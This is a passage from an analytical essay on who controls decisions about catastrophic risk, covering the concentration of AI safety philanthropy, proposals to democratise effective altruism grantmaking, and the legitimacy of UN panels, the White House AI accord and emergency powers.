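Moskovitz replied to the 2023 post that he had seriously considered letting the movement make funding decisions collectively, but gave up because he couldn't work out who would vote. He had consulted Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who now runs a group that favours choosing decision-makers by lot. Rosenstein told him that an electorate can work if it is everyone who lives in a place, or the whole world, but that he saw no good way to define one for a group like effective altruism.

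Anyone can join a voluntary movement in order to vote. If 10,000 members controlled $10 billion, each vote would direct $1 million on average, so a membership fee of a few hundred dollars wouldn't keep out people who wanted the money. Drawing voters by lot makes it harder to target individuals, but an interest group could still sign up thousands of supporters and expect a proportional share of the seats. Moskovitz mentions an attempted takeover of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, in 2015.

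He also expected voters to favour popular causes. One of the top-rated funds on a donation website linked to the movement dealt with climate change, which already gets far more attention than engineered pandemics. The fund's manager replied that climate philanthropy has mostly followed one mainstream vision of the solution, so a popular cause can contain neglected work. That is a fair point about climate, but members might still vote for causes because they had heard of them.

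Berger's more basic objection was that if democratic control is valuable in itself, that is a reason for control by a much larger public, and a self-selected movement has no special claim. Another commenter argued that a member of the movement has no more right to decide where malaria bed nets go than the Kenyans who would sleep under them. Existential risk affects everyone, so the same argument would give everyone a claim to decide.

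Together these arguments defeat the idea that effective altruists should control billions of dollars by vote, but they don't show that donors should decide alone. Rosenstein's second option, the whole world, is impractical as an electorate, but a random sample of the general public would avoid the membership problem. Moskovitz said he would selfishly like to share the decisions because he doesn't enjoy the responsibility. He also suggested an appeals board for complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation. The funder would keep formal power but have strong reasons to defer to the board.

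### Cremer's reforms

The best-known proposal for collective funding comes from Carla Zoe Cremer, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*. In *EA Structural Reforms*, a draft she circulated to funders, she sorted her ideas into list A, which she was fairly sure about, and list B, which needed more research.

List A proposes that the movement make its funding decisions collectively within five years. Organisers would start by setting aside modest pots of money in a safe cause area and distributing each one by a different method. Every method would include a public phase for collecting and weighing arguments, followed by a vote, for instance by majority. Subject experts would always take part, with appropriate weight. A random sample of members would join them for some decisions, and anyone in the movement or beyond could join for others. At the same time, random samples of members would evaluate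 the decisions of an existing grant committee.

The 2023 post mostly criticises larger proposals, such as those in *Doing EA Better*, a long critique by pseudonymous members of the movement. *Doing EA Better* repeated the five-year deadline and also called for donors to commit a large part of their wealth to bodies under the movement's control, and for the big funders to split into smaller ones within three years. Cremer's experiments with small pots of money would cost little and provide some evidence about grant quality, and her panels to review a committee's decisions wouldn't require donors to give up any money. Even the 2023 post accepts more community input into EA Funds, a set of grant programmes that belongs to the movement more than to any one donor.

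Much of list A is unrelated to voting, including Cremer's requests for legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers, a public list of each organisation's funders, and full reporting of conflicts of interest. A post called *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* gives an example of such a conflict. In July 2021 the movement's umbrella charity granted $177,000 from a fund it ran to its own project, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The grant may still have been excellent.

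Cremer also wanted the movement to reveal more about its leaders' private coordination meeting and about who gets into its conferences. Leaders would debate outsiders at those conferences instead of giving friendly interviews. Members would vote each year on their most serious worries about the central organisations, and one of those organisations would commit beforehand to addressing the top few. List B includes a counter-foundation that would investigate effective altruism and other philanthropy, with a guaranteed minimum budget tied to the movement's spending.

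None of these measures requires anyone to decide who would vote on how to spend billions of dollars, so the best argument against collective funding doesn't apply to them. Cremer's demand that each organisation halve its dependence on the movement's money within five years is harder to assess. Cremer argues that organisations would then have to convince outsiders that their work is good. But in AI safety the most readily available outside money may come from AI companies, and a research institute that replaced the movement's money with theirs could end up less independent.

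### Philanthropy as power

Political theorists object more generally to philanthropy. Reich, who values foundations for their experiments, also describes them as a form of power that hardly anyone can hold to account. Politicians can lose elections and companies can lose customers, but a foundation that chooses badly only has less money left. Where gifts are tax-deductible, the public also funds part of them. If a donor taxed at 37% gives $100, the donor is $63 worse off and the government loses $37 in tax revenue.

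Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), is more concerned with how donors relate to other people. A donor can help people while treating them as unfit to run their own affairs, or while taking over choices those people ought to make together. Theodore Lechterman argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022) that citizens should settle certain common matters jointly, so a gift that settles such a matter for them can be objectionable even if the results are good.

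The usual reply is that donors don't coerce anyone. Arguments for democracy often hold that a state owes its members a say because it can tax and imprison them, and a foundation can do neither. When a commenter made this point under the 2023 post, another answered that critics of billionaire philanthropy think influence over much of the world's population is enough to owe people a say. The first commenter replied that powerful states would then owe a vote to every foreigner they influence.

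How much this matters depends on what the grants pay for. Donors gain little power over anyone by paying a mathematician to study a theoretical problem. They gain some when they fund the research, training and advocacy that determine which dangers officials hear about, though officials can still ignore the advice. Of the five decisions, donors have the most influence over what counts as a catastrophe and which hazards anyone examines, and a legislature can't easily correct the choice of hazards if it never learns which ones were left out.

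Coefficient has accepted part of this argument. In October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures will by default donate any stake they take in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient's funding of AI policy stays independent of any financial interest in the companies the policy would affect. But the theorists' objection would apply even to a donor with no financial interests.

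### The funders in 2025 and 2026

The table shows the nine largest AI safety funders by expected giving in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is itself a small funder in the field, and many of its figures are estimates.

| Funder | Who provides or directs the money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | $1bn |
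| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | not given | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45m |
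| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |

The thirteen funders in the bulletin gave a combined total of about $566 million in 2025, and 72% of it came from Coefficient. If the forecasts for 2026 hold, the total will rise to about $1.85 billion and Coefficient's share will fall to 54%. These shares are rough, because some grants are counted twice when one funder gives through another, and the totals leave out government grants and the companies' spending on their own safety teams. The $1 billion forecast for Coefficient covers catastrophic risks of every kind, and Berger warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year.

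The table makes the funders look more independent of one another than they are. In SFF's main round for 2026, Tallinn, a technology investor, funded $34.1 million of the recommended grants and Moskovitz funded $29 million. Both also put money into the first round of Lightcone Commons. An applicant whom Coefficient turns down can apply to SFF, but some of the money there may also be Moskovitz's.

Existential risk is only part of Coefficient Giving's work. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion to all causes, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Over $400 million went to improving the lives of people and farm animals, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

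The field has grown quickly. In December 2021, Cremer and Kemp searched Open Philanthropy's database and found that the organization had ever given $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risks. The total, $332 million, is less than the two funds behind Coefficient's figure in the table granted in 2025 alone. Other early money came from equally few people. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute the $10 million it started with, and Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

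Funding is also concentrated on one hazard. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that, of about $34 million in recommended grants, 86% went to AI and 7% to biological risks. Someone who thinks AI is by far the greatest danger, and who sees that governments already spend on public health, could defend that split. But a handful of advisers and one donor made the judgement about which hazards deserve attention.

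### AI companies and their staff

Some of the new money comes from the AI industry, whose products the field studies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's programme on AI resilience. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under that programme, but by November it had not published a list of them.

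Companies also contribute to pooled funds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which is worth over £27 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the research organisation's main supporters in 2025, including Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. An organisation with several funders can more easily survive losing one of them. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

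The companies may have more influence as employers than as donors. Berger writes that some people Coefficient tries to recruit think they could do about as much good working on safety at a big AI company, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies. Researchers employed by a company don't appear in tables of grants, and the company can change their projects without asking a grantmaker.

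The companies' staff may soon become large donors as well. According to jenn (2025), in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, many of them know effective altruism and intend to give, and a stock market listing by Anthropic would turn their shares into money they can spend. The post describes 2022, when FTX's wealth reached the movement and members complained of applicants who pretended to share its aims to get grants. The problem then was too much money arriving too fast. Donations from Anthropic's staff would also create a conflict of interest, because donors who still held shares would be funding research into the dangers of a company they partly owned. More donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz, but hundreds of donors with the same employer may have the same blind spots.

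### Sharing out the decisions

Some funders already let other people choose which projects to fund. SFF used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, two of them anonymous. About 40 other people can each approve fast grants for SFF from a budget of $400,000–500,000. Manifund gives money to "regrantors", who make independent decisions in public. Lightcone Commons had confirmed fifteen evaluators by November, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both well known for warning that AI could cause human extinction.

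These systems spread decisions among more people and probably catch some good projects that a single committee would miss, but they still rely on experts picked by organisers or donors. SFF's 2026 round also showed that evaluators don't have the final say. Its organisers admitted that the process had led to a backlash from some evaluators, and that they had not taken forward some applications the evaluators recommended. They then set up an advisory panel of nine outside organisations and had to correct their earlier statements that it could approve or veto grants. On Arnstein's ladder, such a panel sits no higher than placation, where citizens advise and officials decide, and its members aren't ordinary citizens.

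Small donors have had even less influence. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 people gave $1.5 million in 2025 to the Emerging Challenges Fund, an average of about $690 each. Longview's grantmakers decided how to spend it. Many donors presumably wanted that, since it saved them from investigating charities themselves. Longview is now closing the fund.

Actual votes have involved small sums. The movement's forum has held donation elections, in which users vote on how to divide a pot of tens of thousands of dollars among charities. Commenters under the 2023 post suggested trials that would reveal more. Members could vote on the grants that Open Philanthropy judged to be just above or below its bar, where a mistake in either direction would matter little. Or they could vote several times on how to divide a small pot, using different voting rules and definitions of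 membership. Moskovitz's worry about the electorate would look less serious for small sums if the results barely changed with the definition, but he would have been right if they changed a lot.

### How AI safety built itself as a field

Donors and researchers belong to overlapping groups. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how people concerned about AI came to share beliefs, methods and institutions through online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

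They conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might read a book on superintelligent AI, join a campus group, get career advice from the movement and take a job at an AI company, then read and discuss safety papers on the community's forums. Members now work in industry, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas reach people who have never heard of it.

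Shazeda Ahmed, the lead author, said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the work began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's main vehicle for such giving. Her team noticed that many of the people drawn to the field had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, philosophy or physics. Much of the research appeared on web forums without peer review, and authors built on one another's posts very quickly. The community also had its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations. Ahmed considers much of this harmful, and said that established institutions had fallen for hype.

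The study describes a culture well, but it can't show how much of it is due to money. A search that starts from a list of grants will mostly find people who wanted and got them, and researchers who work on the same risks without the movement's support will be harder to see. The team also deliberately left out rival communities, such as researchers on bias and other present harms of AI, so the study offers no comparison. Climate scientists and economists also recruit students and read one another's work. Some readers have overstated the findings. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study to describe a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking, but Ahmed and her colleagues mostly trace how the community formed and spread its ideas.

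*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 specialists, found a wide range of views on the main questions, including some dissent from the field's standard stories, though everyone interviewed was at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building its own institutions, the field escaped some of the burdens of academia but may have lost some of academia's strengths. Peer review by strangers is probably one of those strengths, because a reviewer from another field is more likely to question assumptions that insiders share.

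### Do critics keep quiet?

Cremer and Luke Kemp both worked at institutes within the field when they published *Democratising Risk*, which criticises the field's dominant approach. Cremer described the experience on the movement's forum in December 2021. The paper was in its 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because the pair expected them to be sceptical. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish. Some people, often senior scholars, told them in private that criticising central figures might make it impossible to get funding from the movement, and some tried to stop the paper's publication. Other members assessed the arguments on their merits and improved them, and many thanked the pair privately.

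Cremer wrote that she didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. Her account is therefore good evidence that scholars were afraid and that some acted on that fear, but weak evidence that any donor would have punished them. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that he was sorry about what had happened to them and wanted to help fund serious criticism. Cremer wrote her list of reforms in response to offers like this.

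*Doing EA Better* was published anonymously, which suggests the same fear. One of its critics answered that the movement is unusually open to criticism. He and a co-author had argued that effective altruists spent most of their money in highly suboptimal ways, and their colleagues had rewarded them for it. He asked which major critics, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had needed a pseudonym or suffered for speaking out.

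His experience is evidence that members can say unwelcome things and prosper. But an argument that the movement could do more good with its money accepts the movement's aim, whereas Cremer and Kemp objected to how the field defines its aim and to the influence of its funders. An organisation may welcome advice on how to reach its goals and still make life hard for people who question those goals. Any list offered in answer to his question will also leave out critics who decided to say nothing.

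Oliver Habryka, who later announced Lightcone Commons, has admitted to keeping quiet in this way. He had concerns about FTX but felt intimidated and chose not to share them more widely, which he counts among the worst mistakes of his career. If someone that well established kept quiet about a major donor, a junior researcher might well do the same.

In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant a few days after announcing it, because it considered the recipient's public statements objectionable and contrary to its values. SFF's organisers say they don't want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. A donor is entitled to such a policy, and SFF's announcement doesn't suggest that the recipient had criticised the fund. But other applicants will have learned that they can lose a grant over public remarks, and some will be careful about criticism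 that SFF would have tolerated.

### How to tell whether money steers research

Money is supposed to influence which topics researchers choose. A donor who pays for work on pandemics wants more of it. It is worse if money influences what researchers conclude, or whether they publish. Useful data would distinguish the effect on topics from the effects on conclusions and publication.

The correlations published so far don't settle even the simpler question about topics. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, receives about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In AI governance, the money came before the publications. The interpretability result might show that researchers follow their own interests, or only that grants are the wrong measure of funding, because AI companies employ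 interpretability researchers directly. A better dataset would include salaries and computing power, and record who paid each author at the time of writing.

Comparing applicants who barely got a grant with those who barely missed one is better than comparing funded researchers with everyone else, because people who already agree with a funder are more likely to apply. In July 2026 a programme called grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applications. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the applications, so at least 58 endorsed applications got no money from that round. A researcher could follow both groups for several years and compare their topics, their conclusions and how often they criticise major funders. With so few people, only a large difference would show up, so several funders would have to combine their records to detect smaller ones.

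Sudden changes in funding offer another way to test whether money influences conclusions. When FTX collapsed, its grantees lost expected money for reasons unrelated to their research. The Long-Term Future Fund, an older programme within the movement, gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but $1.2 million in 2025. If money does influence conclusions, people who lose a funder they depended on should then change what they write more than similar people whose funding continues. The test will not detect any influence if they move to another employer with the same outlook.

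Withheld criticism is harder to measure, because people who are afraid to criticise a funder may also be afraid to admit it in a survey. A list experiment can estimate how many have held back without revealing who they are. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with a list that adds "I have held back criticism of a funder". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, the difference implies that about 30% have held back. With 300 people in each half, the margin of error would be roughly 16 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 46%. A small field would struggle to recruit enough people to narrow that range much, but even 14% would be about one researcher in seven.

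Funders hold most of the other records. Coefficient publishes a database of its grants, but Manifund found at least one grant of $160 million that wasn't in it. The comparison between near misses and narrow successes also requires the rejected applications and the reviewers' scores, which only the funders can release.

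## The case for governments and international bodies

A legislature could require foundations to release their rejected applications and reviewers' scores. It could also require AI companies to report accidents, or forbid them to build a particular system. Expert panels and donors have no such powers. Citizens authorise a government to use these powers and can remove it at the next election, but they cannot vote out a donor such as Moskovitz or the members of a Delphi panel. Governments can therefore claim procedural legitimacy, which matters most when results will arrive too late to be used to judge the decision-makers.

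Existential risks cross national borders, where most of a government's powers end. A country of 80 million people has about 1% of the world's population. If it permits an experiment that might kill everyone, 99% of the expected deaths are abroad, among people who can't vote there, so even a very democratic government has little electoral reason to consider them. A ban in one country may also achieve nothing, because another country may permit the experiment. This is the unilateralist's curse, which applies to countries as well as laboratories. If ten countries decide independently, each with a 10% chance of wrongly permitting the experiment, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. They could lower that chance by deciding together, and only states can make an agreement that binds the companies and laboratories on their territory.

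So far governments have used these powers sparingly. Most of what they do about global catastrophe is assess it.

### The UK's risk register

The British government publishes a National Risk Register, which the Cabinet Office compiles from the longer, classified National Security Risk Assessment. Government departments assess the emergencies in their own fields with help from outside specialists. For each emergency, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, estimate its likelihood over the next five years (two for deliberate attacks), and score its impact from 1 to 5. The 2023 edition of the register covers 89 risks. Officials merge some scenarios they consider too sensitive to publish, or leave them out of the register.

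The scales suit floods and power cuts better than extinction. The top impact score starts at about 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that kills 2,000 people gets the same score as one that kills everyone. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%. A hazard with a 0.1% chance of ending humanity in any five-year period would have about a 2% chance of doing so over a century, twice the figure for hazard A, but it would fall in the same band as a hazard with a one-in-a-billion chance. Officials treat AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, a long-term one that makes other emergencies more likely or worse, and they don't score it on this grid.

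Publishing a risk assessment at least lets outsiders check it. In the 2017 edition, officials thought that an outbreak of a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in the UK, and they considered pandemic influenza a far greater threat. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people there. In 2024 the public inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. New Zealand used to classify its assessment, and critics judged it harshly once the government let them read it.

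### Two international panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It summarises research on general-purpose AI and its risks without recommending policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. The British government provides the secretariat.

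The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has a more formal mandate. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

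Member states adopted these terms without a vote in August 2025, but by February 2026 the United States objected. Three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, and the Assembly approved the resulting 40 members by 117 votes to 2, AP reported. The US and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states cast no vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the selection had not been transparent. She had a point about the selection, because UN staff screened the candidates and the states voted on a finished list. Ukraine abstained because of one Russian member, whom it apparently couldn't vote against separately.

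The nationalities in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) give this regional balance, with the Middle East and Türkiye counted under Asia:

| Region | Members | Share of panel | Approximate share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 12 | 30% | 59% |
| Europe | 12 | 30% | 9% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 19% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 8% |
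| North America | 3 | 7.5% | 5% |
| Oceania | 1 | 2.5% | under 1% |

North America and Europe supply 37.5% of the members, compared with 79% of the Delphi experts whose region is known. Africa's share of the members roughly matches its share of the world's population, but Asia's is too low because the selection balances countries and caps each at two members. India has one member, the same number as Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 inhabitants.

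The members may only synthesise existing research, must not cover military uses of AI, and must keep their annual reports "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The UN Secretariat has to support them within its existing resources. The Assembly also encourages companies and foundations to contribute, provided they do so publicly. The panel could therefore end up depending on the same kinds of donors as the rest of the field.

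In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first findings in its *Preliminary Report*. The central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His statement doesn't indicate how large the risk is, since a risk of 0.01% and a risk of 20% would both rule out a guarantee. The panel also warned that governments may not get clear evidence until it is too late to use it. Governments therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough, because the panel isn't allowed to prescribe anything. Bengio leads the teams behind both reports, so governments that compare them aren't getting two fully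 independent opinions.

### Two days in Geneva

The panel presents its reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that the Assembly created in the same resolution. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states were entitled to attend, and the co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* nevertheless describes it as the first international AI forum at which all 193 sat at the same table. More than 60 ministers and 1,000 other organisations took part. Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* describes a closed meeting of delegates whom the organisers had vetted.

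Consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that most groups ranked safety as their first priority, and only governments ranked capacity-building first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and regulate AI.

The meeting itself produced a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

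- AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
- Everyone should protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would refuse to sign any of these, and none deals specifically with catastrophic risk. Three legal scholars who read the national statements found less agreement than the summary implies (*Dialogue as Governance*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The EU, Australia and Uruguay appealed to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The statements contained very little on where states could work to stop AI becoming a danger to peace. The scholars thought access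 to the technology was the only recurring theme that could lead to real commitments. The United States and China attended but were reluctant to make commitments with everyone else, according to Komaitis's *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026).

A wider group of decision-makers will often choose a different agenda, which may disappoint people who work on existential risk. A government whose citizens have little access to AI may reasonably care more about clinics and schools than about superintelligence. The ministers were also answering the question the Assembly had set, because the resolution ties the Dialogue to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health and similar matters. A meeting about extinction might have produced other priorities.

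The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. The president of the UN General Assembly appointed its co-chairs in October 2026, and they must first hold consultations in which governments try to agree on priority areas. Campaigners want a citizens' track alongside the official one. The Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

### Decisions by executives

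The agreements that most directly involved the leading AI companies in 2026 did not go through the UN or any legislature. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's current term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that each company promises controls that monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and chemical or biological threats, and an internal team that checks whether the controls work. An outside auditor assesses both, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement.

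The accord is voluntary. The government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method, and the companies will meet among themselves to agree on standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories acknowledged that the measures might later become law. In October Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

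The case for governments rests on their power to compel disclosure and bind companies. With this accord, the government with the most leverage over frontier AI chose to do neither. If a company's auditor finds something alarming, the accord gives the public no right to hear about it. The companies may still keep every promise, and outside auditors would be an improvement on companies only testing themselves.

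The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides planned to compare how they test advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (UA.News, *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*). Such a channel could be very useful because each government has reasons to hide an accident from its rival, and a wrong guess about what happened could do more harm than the accident itself.

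Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. An unwritten understanding is quick to reach and may calm both sides, but nobody can verify it, and either leader's successor can deny that it exists.

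American voters elected Trump, so his decisions have some democratic authority. But the argument that consensus conferences are unnecessary depends on an elected parliament having already debated the issue. No one in Congress debated the accord, proposed an amendment or voted on it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and has said that this can't wait until 2027.

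### Emergency powers

Governments that do use their powers may overuse them. Cremer and Kemp warn that fear of human extinction would be an ideal excuse for emergency powers, which let leaders set aside ordinary laws and escape oversight. They call this the "Stomp Reflex". It often begins with securitisation, moving an issue from ordinary politics into national security, where unelected military and intelligence officials have more control. Temporary measures can then become permanent.

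Their main example is nuclear command. The threat of sudden war led the US to give the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. Missiles could reach the US in about half an hour, so there is a case for letting one person order retaliation without waiting for Congress. The short warning time doesn't justify letting one person start a nuclear war, but the president has that authority too. Members of Congress have introduced bills to require its consent for a first strike, but none has become law.

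Secrecy grew along with the nuclear arsenal. Cremer and Kemp doubt that it did much to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but they think it weakened democratic control of the military. For existential risk, secrecy does extra damage because it hides the estimates of the risk. If officials classify the evidence that a danger is real, voters can't tell whether a measure is necessary or the danger is just a pretext for it.

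Some of the evidence on emergency powers is less clear than the nuclear case. One study that Cremer and Kemp cite found that more people died in natural disasters when leaders used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. The powers may have increased the death toll, or poorly prepared governments may have used them more often.

The usual reply is that legislatures can supervise emergency powers, but legislatures also panic. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers of detention and surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Oversight works better when legislators set the rules before a crisis, give each power an expiry date, and have to vote to renew it. Oversight can also reduce secrecy when there is no crisis. In 2021 a House of Lords committee criticised the British government for keeping too much of its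 risk assessment secret, and the government's 2023 risk register disclosed considerably more.

### Surveillance as a remedy

Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) is that some future technology could make it extremely likely that civilisation will be devastated unless the world gets much better at policing and at acting together. He describes several ways this could happen. Weapons of mass destruction might become easy for anyone to make. A state might become able to destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation. A scientific experiment might have a disastrous result that few people expected. Or many people might each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe.

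For the first of these, Bostrom discusses constant surveillance of everyone. People would wear "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, and officials could send police or drones when they saw something suspicious. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and acknowledges that a tyrant could use such a system. But Cremer and Kemp point to a box on policy implications, where he wrote that dealing with such technologies would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before anyone invents them. A minister who wanted more surveillance could quote the box and leave out the caveats.

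Even an accurate system would flag a huge number of innocent people. If one person in ten million were planning mass murder, a world of eight billion people would have about 800 plotters. A system that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everybody else would raise 80 million false alarms, about 100,000 for each real plotter.

The risk created by the response could also outweigh the benefit. Suppose surveillance would remove a 1% risk of extinction but might lead to a permanent tyranny that destroys half the value of the future. It would be worth having only if the chance of that tyranny were below 2%, before counting its ordinary drawbacks. Political forecasts are nowhere near that precise, and the officials making this forecast might also run the surveillance system. Surveillance of citizens would also do nothing about a state that could safely strike first. Cremer and Kemp observe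 that the states, companies and militaries behind the most dangerous technologies often control the means of surveillance too.

Cremer and Kemp would rather see governments restrict the technologies themselves. The US tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention then banned hostile uses of weather modification. They think the ban curtailed research. If so, states can stop a technology by agreement without watching everyone. However, the states gave up little, since nobody had shown that changing the weather wins wars. Frontier AI already earns its makers billions of dollars, and a ban on it would be much harder to agree on and enforce.

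### What democracies have averted

The best evidence for elected governments is their record on smaller disasters. Cremer and Kemp note from earlier research that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and make war less likely. The standard explanation for why they prevent famines is that a free press reports hunger early and a government that ignores the reports loses votes. The evidence on war is strongest for pairs of democracies, which rarely or never fight each other. It is less reassuring about how a democracy behaves towards an autocracy with nuclear weapons.

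The explanation for famines only partly applies to human extinction. Hunger is visible and builds up over months, while voters can still punish someone for it. Nobody can vote against a government after an extinction, so voters would have to reward prevention in advance, and some evidence suggests they don't. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied US presidential elections and found that voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. This gave politicians an incentive to wait until a disaster happened, even though each dollar spent on preparedness saved an estimated 15 dollars in later damage.

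A published assessment can help a little, because journalists and opposition parties can quote it before a disaster. The British Covid inquiry could compare officials' expectations with what happened because the forecasts were on record. But that comparison came too late to help the people who had died, and nobody would be left to hold an inquiry after an extinction.

### Governments and the people they speak for

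Many of the governments in these international bodies can't claim that their citizens authorised them. According to the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. This weakens the case that governments are legitimate more than the case that they are effective. China's leaders can control Chinese companies whether or not they were elected. A treaty on superintelligence would be worth little without them, but their signature wouldn't show that China's 1.4 billion people had accepted the risk.

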